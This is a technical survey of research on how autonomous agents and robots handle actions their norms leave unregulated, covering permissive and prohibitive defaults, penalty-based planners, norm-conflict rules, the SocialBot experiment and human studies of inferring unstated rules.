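In *Autonomous Agents and Policy Compliance*, Tummala and Inclezan (2025) attach penalty points to norms so that a planner can distinguish minor breaches from serious ones. Their main test domain is a small town with 14 locations, where a self-driving car is subject to 11 rules. Breaking a rule adds one to three points. On one trip, the car took 30 time units in emergency mode, which prioritizes time, and incurred 15 points by speeding and ignoring a "Do not enter" sign. In non-emergency mode, it took 67 units and incurred no points.

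The rules about pedestrians and school buses need stronger protection, so Tummala and Inclezan suggest a penalty such as 50 points and exclude any plan that would incur it. With this change, the car stopped for people crossing the road even in an emergency, whereas the older Risky mode had planned to drive on. In the domain with rooms and doors, the new planner took under half a second, compared with two to four seconds for the older one. It was slower in the traffic domain, at about 4 to 19 seconds, because it also had to choose speeds, but an improved version took under six seconds.

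In this system, the robot incurs a penalty only for breaking a prohibition or obligation. An unregulated action carries no penalty, just like an explicitly permitted one, so the planner has a permissive default for everything the norms omit. Tummala (2023) noticed this problem early in the project, in *Penalization Framework For Autonomous Agents Using Answer Set Programming*. Since nobody can write a penalty for every possible action, Tummala asks whether the framework should have a default value for the rest. A value of zero gives a permissive default, and a prohibitively high one gives a prohibitive default. With a value in between, the robot would move the chair if that saved enough time, but the same penalty would apply to recording a conversation unless the designer set it separately for different kinds of action.

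### Explaining a choice that no norm covers

Merhout and Inclezan (2026), in *Explainability Framework for Policy-Aware Autonomous Agents*, use the penalties to explain an agent's decisions. When someone asks why the agent did something, the program makes a new plan in which the agent must do the opposite, then reports which norms that plan breaks. They test this on a hospital's nurse schedule with twenty policies, eighteen of them about individual nurses' preferences.

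The explanation is simple if a policy covers the nurse. Zelda had a particular Saturday off because she prefers Saturdays off, and any other schedule would break that policy. Howard has no such policy. When asked why he did not have the day shift on a certain date, the program searched for a schedule in which he did. It could not establish the best one within the five-second limit, so it used the latest one it had found, in which Yanni lost her preferred day shift. The program cited Yanni's preference in its explanation and added that other schedules might break different policies.

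Merhout and Inclezan showed both explanations to 12 people. Nine said each made sense at first reading. Five wanted more information about Howard's case, and three wanted more about Zelda's. The sample is too small to establish a difference, but one participant objected that the note about other schedules should have given all the reasons for the decision.

This method can explain an unregulated action only when the alternative would have broken another norm. A ward robot could explain moving the chair by saying that the medication would otherwise have been late. But if it records a conversation when not recording would have incurred no penalty, the method gives no reason for the recording. A robot that stores the third status could at least report that no norm covers recordings and that its mode allowed it to go ahead, so hospital staff would know what to fix.

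### Belief intervals

AOPL has one category for all unregulated actions. A robot that learns norms from people may need to distinguish an action nobody has mentioned from one about which people disagree. Sarathy, Scheutz and Malle, in *Learning Behavioral Norms in Uncertain and Changing Contexts*, give each norm an interval [α, β] between 0 and 1, where α is the weight of the evidence for the norm and β is 1 minus the weight of the evidence against it. The width, β − α, is the weight not yet committed to either side. The first three norms in the table come from the paper's library example.

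| Norm | Interval | For | Against | Uncommitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelling is forbidden | [0.9, 1] | 0.9 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Talking is obligatory | [0, 0.3] | 0 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Talking is forbidden | [0.3, 0.6] | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| A norm with no evidence yet | [0, 1] | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Learning starts from the interval in the last row, [0, 1]. Each new observation moves both ends of the interval according to the weights the designer gives to old and new evidence. Suppose the old evidence has weight 0.8 and the new 0.2, and a ward robot is learning whether it may move chairs. If a nurse clearly says yes, the interval changes from [0, 1] to [0.2, 1]. If a second nurse then clearly says no, it becomes [0.16, 0.8], because 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 and 0.8 × 1 = 0.8. Each clear answer reduces the width by a fifth, so after ten clear answers it is about 0.11.

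If the nurses keep disagreeing about an action, the robot ends up with a narrow interval near 0.5. An action nobody has mentioned has the interval [0, 1], whose midpoint is also 0.5, so a single probability would give both actions the same value. The difference matters because more answers will help with the unmentioned action, but someone with authority has to settle the disputed one.

Sarathy and colleagues also have evidence that a robot should learn norms separately for each setting. They showed 100 people pictures of everyday scenes and asked what one is allowed, not allowed or supposed to do there. Another 360 people judged lists of these actions. For each of eight scenes, the researchers took the seven actions that people most often described as permitted, and 84% of these were specific to one scene, as were 95% of the actions one is supposed to do. A robot that has learned what it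 may do in the corridor therefore has little evidence about the patients' rooms, and should start there with wide intervals.

### Indifference and incomparability

*Modeling Contrary-to-Duty with CP-nets* (Calegari, Loreggia and colleagues, 2020) represents norms as preferences between situations that are otherwise alike. In its example, Mary, the mayor of Cattown, has forbidden dogs and let people choose whether to keep a cat. No rule mentions bobcats. John has one in his garden and thinks he may keep it, but Mary thinks he should have asked first.

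A CP-net, short for conditional preference network, has a preference table for each feature of a situation:

- Under the prohibition on dogs, a situation without a dog is better than the same situation with one.
- Under the permission for cats, situations with and without a cat are equally good. This is indifference.
- There is no table for bobcats, so the model does not rank a situation with a bobcat against one without. This is incomparability.

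Strong permission is thus an expressed equal preference, while silence is the absence of any preference. Under this model, Mary and John can agree on every rule in the town and still disagree about the bobcat, and we can't use the model to determine which of them is right.

Calegari and colleagues distinguish two kinds of incomparability. Situations are strongly incomparable if no chain of preferences connects them. A ward with a recording and the same ward without one would be an example, because no norm ranks the two. Situations are weakly incomparable if the preferences connect them but do not rank them. For example, when a routine dose is due for a sleeping patient, entering and delivering it satisfies R2 but breaks R1, while staying out without delivering does the reverse. Both are worse than delivering without entering and better than entering without delivering, but neither is better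 than the other. On the ward, strong incomparability therefore indicates a gap, while weak incomparability can indicate a clash, which the designer can resolve by making one preference depend on another.

The model represents a permission as a liberty to do something or not, unless the permission follows from an obligation. This is a limitation for norms like R3, which lets the robot enter with an urgent dose but does not settle whether it may stay outside. A programmer would have to decide that before putting R3 in a CP-net.

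### The default moves to the planner

All these schemes can record that the norms neither permit nor forbid an action, but the robot still has to act or wait. A setting in the planner determines which it does.

| Scheme | How silence appears | Permissive setting | Prohibitive setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| AOPL with modes | Neither "permitted" nor "¬permitted" | Subordinate mode | Paranoid mode |
| Penalties | No penalty for the action | A missing penalty counts as zero | A missing penalty rules the plan out |
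| Belief intervals | [0, 1] | Act unless the evidence for a prohibition reaches 0.9 | Act only if the evidence for a permission reaches 0.9 |
| CP-nets | No preference table | Treat the two situations as equally good | Keep to the situation without the action |

A designer can easily choose one of these settings by accident. A planner that gives every plan a single score has to compare a plan that includes a recording with one that doesn't. If the recording does not change the score, the planner treats the two plans as equally good rather than incomparable, which is a permissive default. With belief intervals, an action the robot has no evidence about has a midpoint of exactly 0.5, so a rule to act when the midpoint is at least 0.5 allows the action, while a rule that requires more than 0.5 blocks it.

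The third status is still worth keeping because it lets the norm base record only what people have decided. The hospital can try a stricter mode without rewriting any norms, and two robots can share a norm base while running in different modes. Both become harder if a closing line adds its results to the norm base as ordinary permissions or prohibitions, because readers can no longer tell which ones somebody chose.

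The drawback is that a reviewer who reads only the norm base will not see the default. A technician could switch every ward robot from paranoid to subordinate mode, and the robots could then record conversations even though no norm had changed. The hospital should therefore store the mode with the norms, restrict who may change it and log each change.

In paranoid mode, the robot also needs permission to wait if its planner treats waiting as an action, as the planner in the mining domain does.

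## Adding exceptions and resolving conflicts under each default

The norm bases described so far were finished lists, but in practice people state norms one at a time and qualify them later, often without mentioning the norm they are qualifying. Olson and colleagues give the example of Karli, who tells an AI agent not to share her medical records. After she marries, she says it may tell her husband what prescriptions she takes. After she has children, she says it must share her health conditions with them. She never withdraws the original ban, so the agent has to work out how much of it still applies.

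### How the system stores a statement

Karli's statements are only evidence of what she wants. Her ban literally covers telling her mother about a prescription, but she may not mind this and just not have mentioned it. The system therefore keeps every statement unchanged and infers her current norms whenever it needs a verdict.

The system stores each statement as a "norm frame", with a time stamp and three main parts:

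- the behaviour, such as revealing one of Karli's prescriptions to her husband;
- the context, meaning the conditions under which the norm is active, such as Karli having a husband;
- the evaluation, which is obligatory, optional or impermissible.

The planner uses norms only to check a plan it has already chosen, so obligatory and optional behaviours both count as permitted. Karli's statement about her children allows the agent to share her health conditions with them but doesn't prompt it to do so. A ward robot built this way would need something other than R2 to make it start its rounds.

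The system must also be able to determine when one norm covers another. *A Formal Theory of Norms* (Olson, 2025) describes a test that starts by assuming the agent has performed an action. For example, the program assumes the agent has told somebody that Karli has dementia, then checks whether the agent has thereby shared one of her medical records. The check succeeds because the knowledge base lists sharing a dementia diagnosis as a kind of sharing medical records. Without that entry, the program would not apply the ban on sharing medical records to the diagnosis.

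### An inference rule for each default

Under the prohibitive default, an action is permitted only if the program can derive an undefeated permission for it. The permission must be active and cover the action. A prohibition that is active in the same situation defeats it in either of two cases:

- The prohibition is later and covers everything that the permission covers.
- The prohibition covers the action in question but not everything that the permission covers. The order does not matter.

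Under the permissive default, an action is forbidden only if the program can derive an undefeated prohibition. An active permission defeats an earlier prohibition that covers everything the permission covers.

If the derivation fails, the default gives the opposite verdict through negation as failure, as in the one-line versions. The table applies both rules to Karli's statements, and the next paragraphs explain one correction made to the permissive rule.

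| Karli's statements, in order | Action | Prohibitive default | Permissive default |
|---|---|---|---|
| You may tell my husband my prescriptions | Tell him a prescription | Permitted | Permitted |
| The same | Tell him a diagnosis | Forbidden | Permitted |
| Do not share my medical records; you may tell my husband my prescriptions | Tell him a prescription | Permitted | Permitted |
| The same | Tell her employer a prescription | Forbidden | Forbidden |
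| You must tell my children my health conditions; do not share my medical records | Tell the children a condition | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| You may share my medical records; do not tell my husband my prescriptions (either order) | Tell him a prescription | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| The same | Tell her sister a prescription | Permitted | Permitted |
| You may share my medical records; do not upset my husband (either order) | Share a record and upset him | Forbidden | Forbidden |
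| The same | Share a record without upsetting him | Permitted | Permitted |

The printed permissive rule needs a correction because it compares the later permission with the prohibition without checking whether the permission covers the action in question. Olson's code has the same omission. Read literally, the rule lets Karli's permission to tell her husband about prescriptions cancel the whole ban on sharing her records, so the agent may send them to her employer.

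A builder who copies the permissive rule can fix this by adding a condition that the permission must cover the action the program is judging. The prohibitive rule does not have this problem, because its first step is to find a permission that covers the action.

### Why prohibitions win most overlaps

Where a permission and a prohibition overlap, the permission wins only if it is later and lies entirely within the prohibition. (Two norms with the same behaviour count as lying within each other, so the later one wins.)

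It makes sense for a later narrow permission to override a broad prohibition. If the ban on sharing records still covered Karli's prescriptions, her permission to tell her husband about them would have no effect, so she must have meant it as an exception. But a later broad permission, such as "You may share my medical records", has plenty of effect if her husband still may not learn about her prescriptions, so it is weak evidence that she has changed her mind about him. The narrow prohibition therefore survives whether it comes before or after the broad permission.

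Under these rules, a later broad ban cancels an earlier narrow permission, although the reasoning that protects narrow prohibitions would protect narrow permissions too. Once Karli says "do not share my medical records", the agent may no longer tell her children about her health conditions, even though she had required it to. This can cause trouble when people repeat themselves. If Karli makes her two exceptions and later reminds the agent not to share her records, the reminder cancels both. A ward sister who restates R1 at a handover would likewise cancel R3.

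In *Detection and Resolution of Normative Conflicts in Multi-agent Systems*, Santos, Zahn and colleagues give one argument for favouring prohibitions. They point out that nobody violates a permission by not using it, so an agent that obeys the prohibition complies with both norms. The argument does not work for Karli's children, because "you must tell them" is an obligation, which the agent violates by staying silent. The system misses this conflict because it treats obligations as permissions.

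The system also decides which of two norms is narrower by comparing only their behaviours, not their contexts. R1 and R3 both concern entering a room and differ only in context, so R3 overrides R1 only if someone stated it later. A prohibition can be overridden in the same way. Suppose a patient says "do not discuss my results when visitors are here" and later "you may discuss my results". The outcome depends on how the software stores the first instruction, which the patient has no way of knowing. If it stores the visitors as context, the later permission overrides the prohibition and the robot may discuss the results in front of them. If it stores the behaviour as "discussing results in front of visitors", the prohibition still applies.

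### How far a permission reaches

Olson, Salas-Damian and Forbus (2024) ranked norms by time and specificity, without assuming any default, in *A Defeasible Deontic Calculus for Resolving Norm Conflicts*. Their calculus follows the textbook logic, in which a prohibition extends to every more specific behaviour but a permission does not. For example, if cooking is forbidden, so is cooking vegetables, but if cooking is optional, it follows only that cooking vegetables is not obligatory.

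Obligations do not extend to more specific behaviours either, which removes some apparent conflicts. "You must cook on Monday" is compatible with "helping to cook in the morning is optional", because other kinds of cooking would satisfy the obligation. Likewise, a duty to deliver medication does not conflict with a norm that makes using the staff lift optional.

Permissions this weak would let a robot with a prohibitive default do little, because everything it does is more specific than the permission's wording. The 2026 rules therefore extend a permission to every way of performing the behaviour, unless a prohibition defeats it. For example, the system infers from "you may share my preferences" that it may share any of the speaker's preferences with anyone.

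Olson accepts that this assumption will give bad results when a speaker has not yet stated all the exceptions, but considers it reasonably safe because people can add them later. That seems right for a taste in drinks, but if a robot has already disclosed a patient's diagnosis, adding an exception cannot undo the disclosure. A prohibitive default would not prevent this, since it applies only to actions that no permission covers. The designer has to keep permissions for sensitive actions narrow, or have the robot ask about exceptions when someone first gives it a broad permission.

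### Where the defaults still disagree

Olson and colleagues prove four theorems about the prohibitive default. A later permission makes an exception to a prohibition that covers it, and a later prohibition cancels a permission that it covers. A narrower prohibition makes an exception to a permission no matter which was stated first, and so does a prohibition that only partly overlaps the permission. They remark that all four theorems also hold under the permissive default, except when nobody has stated any norms.

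The remark is correct for the theorems, which concern the actions that one permission and one prohibition both cover. But even after somebody has stated a norm, the defaults still differ on every action that the existing norms do not cover, such as telling Karli's husband a diagnosis when she has mentioned only prescriptions. Olson and colleagues say that sharing her other medical information remains impermissible in this example, which is true only under the prohibitive default.

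With several norms, the two rules can even disagree about an action that the norms do cover. Suppose that ward staff tell a robot, in this order:

1. Do not move furniture.
2. Do not move anything in bay 4.
3. You may move chairs.
4. You may move anything on wheels in bay 4.

Under the prohibitive default, the robot may move a wheeled chair in bay 4 only if a single permission holds against both prohibitions. The permission for chairs fails because the ban on moving things in bay 4 covers this chair but not all chairs. The permission for wheeled things fails because the ban on furniture covers this chair but not every wheeled thing, such as a drip stand. Moving the chair is therefore forbidden.

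Under the permissive default, a different permission can defeat each prohibition. The permission for chairs falls within the ban on furniture, and the permission for wheeled things falls within the ban for bay 4. Both permissions are later, so they defeat both prohibitions and the robot may move the chair. This is probably what the staff meant, since they made an exception to each ban and the chair fits both. The prohibitive rule is more cautious than they intended, so the robot should ask.

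Comparing norms two at a time can miss such problems. Santos and colleagues report that every conflict-detection method they surveyed handles only pairs. Suppose one norm requires the robot to take a sample to laboratory A or laboratory B, a second forbids taking it to A, and a third forbids taking it to B. No two of these norms conflict, but the robot can't obey all three.

### The SocialBot experiment

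Olson and colleagues tested the prohibitive rule with SocialBot, an agent that talks to people through Microsoft Teams. Users tell it what food, drink and academic topics they like or dislike, and what it may share. Other users can then ask about those preferences. SocialBot shares a preference only if it can derive that the user who stated it permits disclosure. Otherwise it replies that it can't say.

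The researchers wrote 1,536 synthetic dialogues to cover the different kinds of conflict. Each contains two preferences, two norms and a question. In one dialogue, Plato likes juice and soda. He tells SocialBot not to share his preferences about drinks with Socrates, then says that it may share his preferences about juice. When Socrates asks what Plato likes, the correct answer is "I can't say". Both norms apply to telling Socrates about juice, but neither is a special case of the other, so the prohibition takes precedence.

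SocialBot answered all 1,536 questions correctly. This is good evidence that the program implements the prohibitive rule as its designers intended, at least for two norms at a time. It is much weaker evidence that the rule captures what people want, because the only action was sharing a preference, the researchers supplied the correct answers themselves, and each dialogue involved only one person's norms. The researchers did not test the permissive rule, and dialogues with two norms could not reveal a disagreement like the one over the chair in bay 4.

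The statistical comparison was also undemanding. The researchers compared SocialBot with random guessing among five possible answers, which would almost never get every dialogue right. A more useful comparison would be a bot that ignores the norms and refuses to share anything. In the 20 dialogues that Olson prints, the correct answer is a refusal in ten, "I don't know" in six and a disclosure in four. A bot that said "I don't know" when it had nothing to disclose and refused otherwise would get 16 right, though these 20 may not be typical of the full set.

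Some of the answers marked correct also seem to reveal what the owner wanted to hide. SocialBot looks up the preference first and checks permission only if it finds one. When Socrates asks whether Plato likes pizza, it says "I don't know", because Plato has never mentioned pizza. When he asks whether Plato likes juice, it says "I can't say". A user who notices the pattern can infer that Plato likes juice. The prohibitive default covers sharing a preference, but nobody applied it to the refusal, which can reveal the same information. Checking permission first and giving the same reply whether or not the bot has the information would prevent this.

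Karli's wishes about her own records suit a system that follows one person's norms. On a ward, though, the sister, the doctor and the patient may all state norms about the same room. If the robot ranked norms by time alone, a visitor who spoke last could overrule the sister, so the robot would first have to decide who has authority over what. The 2024 paper lists authority as a common way to resolve conflicts, alongside time and specificity, but neither version of the system uses it.

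### An earlier planner with an implicit default

Olson and colleagues criticise the planner in NoA, a design for software agents that carry out contracts, for its unstated permissive default. Obligations have a larger role in NoA than in SocialBot because they motivate the agent to act (Kollingbaum and Norman, 2003). Prohibitions restrict the agent, and permissions allow it to pursue certain activities.

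The default is hidden in the definition of an acceptable action. According to Kollingbaum, Norman and colleagues, in *Norm Refinement*, an action is consistent with the agent's norms if it passes three tests:

- The action is not currently forbidden.
- None of its effects is currently forbidden.
- None of its effects counteracts an obligation.

An action that no norm mentions automatically passes the first test and passes the others unless one of its effects causes a problem. No test requires a permission, so permissions matter only because they can override prohibitions.

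NoA has an advantage for norms like "do not upset my husband", which forbid an effect rather than a particular action. Each NoA plan lists its effects, so the software can compare them with the norms. SocialBot's rules would have to infer from background knowledge that a disclosure will upset the husband. Both approaches miss effects that nobody recorded.

NoA also leaves conflicts to be settled by negotiation. It classifies an obligation by whether all, some or none of the ways of fulfilling it are consistent with the other norms. In the paper's example, a research agent must analyse a company's data without disclosing it or exceeding its budget. One analysis service is free but requires users to publish their data, and the other costs too much. Neither option is consistent with the other norms, so the agent has to go back to the company. The parties can then narrow a prohibition, widen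 the obligation or add a permission. If a routine dose is due while the patient is asleep, ward staff could widen R2 so that the robot may leave the dose at the nurses' station. Under SocialBot's rules, one norm would override the other and no one would be told about the conflict.

### Accepting a new norm

A robot can combine automatic ranking with this kind of negotiation. It ranks the norms to predict what a new statement will change, then checks the prediction with the speaker:

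1. Store the statement with its speaker, time and original wording. Check that the speaker has authority over the matter.
2. Derive the verdicts for a set of test cases with and without the new norm. For each existing norm that might overlap, include an action that both cover and an action that only one covers. Add some cases that involve several norms.
3. List every verdict that changes. Also list any existing prohibition that still blocks part of a new permission, and report a statement that changes nothing, since the speaker presumably expected it to have some effect.
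4. Ask the speaker about the results in ordinary language, starting with actions that could cause harm or are hard to undo. Until the speaker answers, follow the stricter verdict and call a member of staff if waiting could hurt someone.
5. Store the answer as a norm of its own, with a later time stamp than the statement it qualifies.

Suppose the ward sister adds "do not enter patients' rooms at night" to R1–R4, with R3 stated after R1. The table shows how this ban changes the verdicts on entering a room at night.

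| Patient and dose | Prohibitive default | Permissive default |
|---|---|---|
| Asleep, urgent | Permitted, now forbidden | Permitted, now forbidden |
| Asleep, routine | Still forbidden | Still forbidden |
| Awake, urgent | Still forbidden | Permitted, now forbidden |
| Awake, routine | Still forbidden | Permitted, now forbidden |

The new ban cancels R3 at night, so under either default the robot should ask whether it may still bring urgent medication to sleeping patients then. Under the permissive default, it should also ask about patients who are awake. If the sister says that urgent deliveries may continue, the robot has to store her answer as a new permission dated after the ban. If it kept R3 with its old date, the ban would still cancel R3 and the patient would not get the dose.

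## What people mean by leaving an action out when they teach rules

Ward staff would soon tire of a robot that asked about every action its rules don't mention, so the robot should first infer what it can from how they teach. Suppose a nurse tells a new porter, "Don't use the east lift, and don't use the one by the kitchen." Most listeners would conclude that the other lifts are fine. If she says, "You can use the east lift, and the one by the kitchen," most would conclude that the others are off limits. A robot that applied the same default to both instructions would misunderstand one of them.

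### Experiments with invented rules

Nichols and Gaus (2018), in *Unspoken Rules*, tested what people infer about actions that rules leave out, using rules that nobody could have known beforehand. In one study, participants read about a farm whose mice follow just two rules. Some participants learned that mice were permitted to enter the red barn and the yellow barn, while others learned that both barns were forbidden. Everyone then judged whether a mouse could enter the green barn, which neither rule mentioned. Participants who had learned permissions inferred that the green barn was forbidden, and those who had learned prohibitions inferred that it was allowed.

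The evidence in Gaus and Nichols's earlier paper was more mixed. In the first study, with 114 people recruited online, those who learned prohibitions reliably inferred that other actions were allowed, but the answers of those who learned permissions did not differ from chance. Another study, with 49 people, had the same result. The inference from "these are forbidden" to "the rest is allowed" therefore looks somewhat more robust than the inference from "these are allowed" to "the rest is forbidden", although later experiments found both.

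Another 93 people learned two permissions, two prohibitions or one of each. Those who learned one of each tended to assume that actions the rules left out were allowed. Their answers differed only slightly from those of the prohibition group (*t* = 2.05, where *t* measures a difference relative to the scatter in the answers) and much more from those of the permission group (*t* = 6.98). Nichols and Gaus found the same tendency in 2018, but people were less likely to assume a new action was allowed when it might cause harm.

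In *Underdetermination and Obligation Rules*, Stegall, Mikhail and colleagues (2023) repeated the barn experiment with 80 adults and added a group of 40 who learned two obligations, "mice must visit the red barn" and "mice must visit the yellow barn". Participants rated a visit to the green barn by a mouse called Marky on three scales from 1 to 6 (midpoint 3.5). The table gives the averages.

| Rules taught | Permissible | Forbidden | Obligatory |
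|---|---|---|---|
| Two permissions | 1.93 | 5.02 | 1.34 |
| Two prohibitions | 5.74 | 1.52 | 2.36 |
| Two obligations | 4.02 | 2.68 | 1.32 |

The first two rows are clear. After two obligations, the permissibility rating was not reliably above the midpoint, though the rating for "forbidden" was reliably below it. Stegall and colleagues conclude that adults infer liberty from obligations too, but the spread of the answers suggests something else. The standard deviation was 2.27, close to the maximum of about 2.5 for an average of 4.02 on this scale, which would require everyone to answer either 1 or 6. So many adults were sure that the visit was fine and many others were sure that it wasn't, rather than all agreeing that it was probably fine.

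None of the three groups inferred that Marky had to visit the green barn. People seem to expect a teacher to state duties outright, so a robot should not infer that it must do something the teacher didn't mention.

The researchers also told a simpler version of the story to 103 children aged 4 to 6, with "okay", "not okay" and "have to" in place of the formal terms. After two prohibitions, 25 of 35 children said Marky could enter the green barn. After two permissions, 23 of 34 said he could not, which narrowly missed statistical significance. After two obligations, 23 of 33 said he could not, so the children leaned the opposite way from the adults. Stegall and colleagues planned to test 120 children and were still collecting data. *Reasoning Beyond Explicit Rules* (2026), a later article on the same question, has a sample of 120. It reports that children who learned prohibitions were restrictive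 about new actions until age 5, unlike adults.

These results should be applied to robots with some caution. The adults were mostly or entirely American, and Stegall and colleagues suggest that adults in cultures with stricter norms might read a list of obligations as forbidding everything else. Participants also had no stake in where the fictional mice went. More importantly, the adults were told that the rule book had only two rules. An omission is much more informative when the list is known to be complete, and a ward sister who has given a robot four rules may well add a fifth later. The experiments also tested how learners interpret rules, whereas a robot's builder needs to know what teachers intend. Interpretation and intent should usually match, because teachers have been learners and choose their words to be understood, but a direct test would ask people to write rules for a robot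 and then ask them about the actions they left out.

### Why the kind of rule is informative

Nichols and Gaus predicted their results from a theory called pedagogical sampling, which assumes that a teacher knows the rules and picks the examples that will help the learner most. It is quickest to name the closed barns if nearly every barn is open, and the open ones if nearly every barn is closed. A learner who expects this can infer from the kind of rule whether the barns the teacher left out are open or closed. Some of Gaus and Nichols's participants reasoned in much this way. One assumed that "if the Green barn was off limits, there would be a rule specifying that".

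The theory competes with an older one by John Mikhail, a legal scholar and one of Stegall's co-authors, who proposed that people are born with a moral grammar that includes a closing rule. According to May's (2023) *Review of Shaun Nichols's Rational Rules*, Nichols shows that people might instead learn the closing rule through pedagogical sampling. A robot's builder doesn't need to settle that dispute, because the staff will expect the robot to draw the inference in either case. But the theories differ on when it should do so. Under pedagogical sampling, the robot has no reason to infer anything from an omission if the teacher did not know the rules, did not have the action in mind or was not trying to be complete.

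For example, a sister who doesn't know that the robot has a microphone cannot have left recording out of her rules on purpose, so her silence is no evidence that she would allow it.

Teachers may also prefer prohibitions for reasons unrelated to the length of the list. *Norms emerge through iterated learning* proposes that people who give practical advice favour short, relevant statements, and that the shortest is often "don't do A". Learners may then infer that A is forbidden when the teacher only meant that it was unwise. If so, a robot that hears "don't take the east corridor, it's slow" could store a ban that nobody intended and count that ban as evidence that all the other corridors are open.

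### A worked example with ten rooms

Some arithmetic shows how much the inference depends on the teacher. Suppose a ward has ten rooms, and the robot considers two possibilities equally likely:

- The ward is mostly open, with eight rooms open to the robot and two closed.
- The ward is mostly closed, with two rooms open and eight closed.

The robot has no idea which rooms are the exceptions. The sister knows, and she states two rules of the same kind. Nine times in ten she gives the shorter list, which names both exceptions. Otherwise she names two rooms at random from the longer list. She says, "Don't enter room 1, and don't enter room 2." The chance that room 3 is open follows in four steps:

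1. In a mostly open ward, the closed rooms make up the shorter list, so she would state two prohibitions with probability 0.9. In a mostly closed ward, she would do so with probability 0.1. Any pair of rooms is equally likely to be the pair she names, so the room numbers don't affect the comparison.
2. The two possibilities started out equally likely, so the probability that the ward is mostly open is now 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.1) = 0.9.
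3. If the ward is mostly open, she has already named both closed rooms, and room 3 is certainly open. If it is mostly closed, two of the remaining eight rooms are open, so the chance for room 3 is 0.25.
4. Overall, the chance that room 3 is open is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.925.

If she had instead said "you may enter room 1 and room 2", the chance would be 0.1 × 0.75 + 0.9 × 0 = 0.075. These figures resemble the adults' ratings after two prohibitions and two permissions, but they depend on the assumption that she usually gives the shorter list. The next table repeats the calculation for two other ways of choosing what to say.

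| How the two rules came about | Chance that room 3 is open after two prohibitions | After two permissions |
|---|---|---|
| The sister gives the shorter list nine times in ten | 92.5% | 7.5% |
| She tosses a coin to decide which list to use | 62.5% | 37.5% |
| Someone picks two rooms at random and she gives their status | 28% | 72% |

The inference is reversed in the last row, where two closed rooms in a random sample are evidence that most rooms are closed. Such a sample is 28 times as likely in the mostly closed ward, because both rooms are closed in 28 of the 45 possible pairs there, compared with one pair in the other ward. So the same two prohibitions support a permissive default if the teacher chose which rooms to mention, and a prohibitive default if the rooms were picked at random. A robot that stores only the prohibitions cannot tell which default they support.

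One permission and one prohibition leave the chance that room 3 is open at 50% if the sister is equally likely to give such a pair in either ward. People in the experiments tended to treat unmentioned actions as allowed after hearing one rule of each kind, so they presumably expected most things to be allowed before they heard any rules. If the robot starts with a 70% probability that the ward is mostly open, room 3 has a 65% chance of being open after a mixed pair.

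Possible harm can also enter the calculation through the starting probability. Suppose the rooms hold radioactive sources, and the robot starts with only a 20% probability that they are mostly open. After two prohibitions, the chance that room 3 is open is 77% instead of 92.5%. This fits the finding that harm weakens the inference to liberty. Whether 77% is high enough to act on also depends on what happens if the robot is wrong, and it is surely too low for a room with a radiation source.

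The same reasoning limits how broadly the robot should interpret a prohibition. May describes the "size principle", which Nichols uses to explain why learners give rules a narrow scope. Under this principle, when several hypotheses fit the evidence and one lies inside another, the smallest is the most probable. Suppose the sister tells the robot to keep out of three of the ten rooms, and these are the ward's only three isolation rooms. If all ten rooms were closed and she had named three at random, the chance of naming exactly those three would be 1 in 120, so it is far more likely that she meant only the isolation rooms.

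May also points out that adults teach children not to lie or steal but rarely spell out the exceptions. This differs from leaving the green barn out of a list of closed barns, which probably means that the barn is open. A teacher who says "don't lie" without mentioning exceptions has not shown that there are none.

### A robot that learns who owns what

Tan, Brawer and Scassellati (2018), in *That's Mine! Learning Ownership Relations and Norms for Robots*, built a system that learns what it may do with other people's belongings. It runs on Baxter, a robot with two arms, and stores what people teach it in three places:

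- general rules that forbid an action under some condition, such as throwing away anything that somebody owns;
- a database of answers about particular objects, each of which allows or forbids one action on one object;
- for each object and person, the probability that the person owns the object.

If the robot estimates a 75% chance that Alexis owns a wallet, it gives "throwing the wallet away is forbidden" a value of 0.75, and leaves the wallet alone if that value exceeds a threshold set by the user. When it has neither a rule nor an answer about an object, it treats the action as allowed.

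The robot learns from both examples and general instructions. If someone forbids it to touch an object, it searches for a rule that covers that object without covering too many objects that people have allowed it to touch. If someone states a rule, the robot checks the rule against its examples and narrows it where the two conflict, because "don't touch my stuff" may mean "don't touch my stuff while I'm using it". Tan and colleagues thus allow for the unstated exceptions that May describes.

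The program does not infer from a permission that other actions are forbidden. When someone states a general permission, the program subtracts it from any rule that forbids the action. If no such rule exists, the permission has no effect. A person could tell Baxter "you may throw away the cans" and "you may throw away the paper cups", expecting it to leave everything else, and it would still treat everything on the table as rubbish.

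The researchers tested the system in a simulation with 20 coloured blocks and three people, each of whom owned five blocks. Three rules forbade throwing away owned blocks, picking up one person's blocks and collecting red blocks. The robot received the correct answers for some blocks and had to work out the rules from them. The table shows the share of all answers that the rules it worked out predicted correctly, averaged over 100 trials.

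| Answers provided | Ownership certain | Ownership uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| All | 99.5% | 88.9% |
| Half | 94.5% | 84.2% |
| A quarter | 78.7% | 76.1% |

A robot that learned nothing and assumed that everything was allowed would score 58.3%. The rules forbade throwing away 15 of the 20 blocks, so this permissive default is right only 25% of the time for that action, compared with about 75% for picking up and collecting. A prohibitive default reverses these scores, for an average of 41.7%. A robot that used a prohibitive default for throwing away and a permissive one for the other two actions would score 75% without learning a single rule, almost as high as the system's score with a quarter of the answers. Someone would have to tell the robot which default suits which action, and the wording of people's rules is one place to look for that information.

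In a second test, the robot had to collect or throw away every block it could without breaking the rules, and it received a correction after each mistake. It made about 6.3 mistakes on each task. Under a permissive default with no learning, it would have made 8.75 when collecting and 15 when throwing away. Tan and colleagues don't give the score for a robot that refuses everything, but the rules imply about 11 mistakes when collecting and only 5 when throwing away, which is fewer than the learner made. Such a robot would be useless for clearing a table, but a simple count of mistakes also gives a leftover can the same weight as a lost photograph.

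When nobody corrected the robot in this test, it treated its prediction as correct and stored it as an example. This was safe in the simulation because every mistake triggered a correction, but it would be risky on a ward. Nurses don't watch a robot all day, so its database would gradually fill with "allowed" entries for actions that nobody had noticed. Someone reading the database later could not distinguish these entries from permissions that people had actually given.

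### A robot that asks what it may do

Baxter learned mostly from what people told it or forbade, but in *What am I allowed to do here?*, Ayub and Wagner (2020) had a robot ask questions. They drove Pepper, a humanoid robot, to ten places on the Penn State campus, two of each kind: bathrooms, classrooms, libraries, offices and kitchens. Pepper first had to recognise the kind of place using its camera. It correctly labelled four of the five places of a kind it had seen before and reported four of the other five as new.

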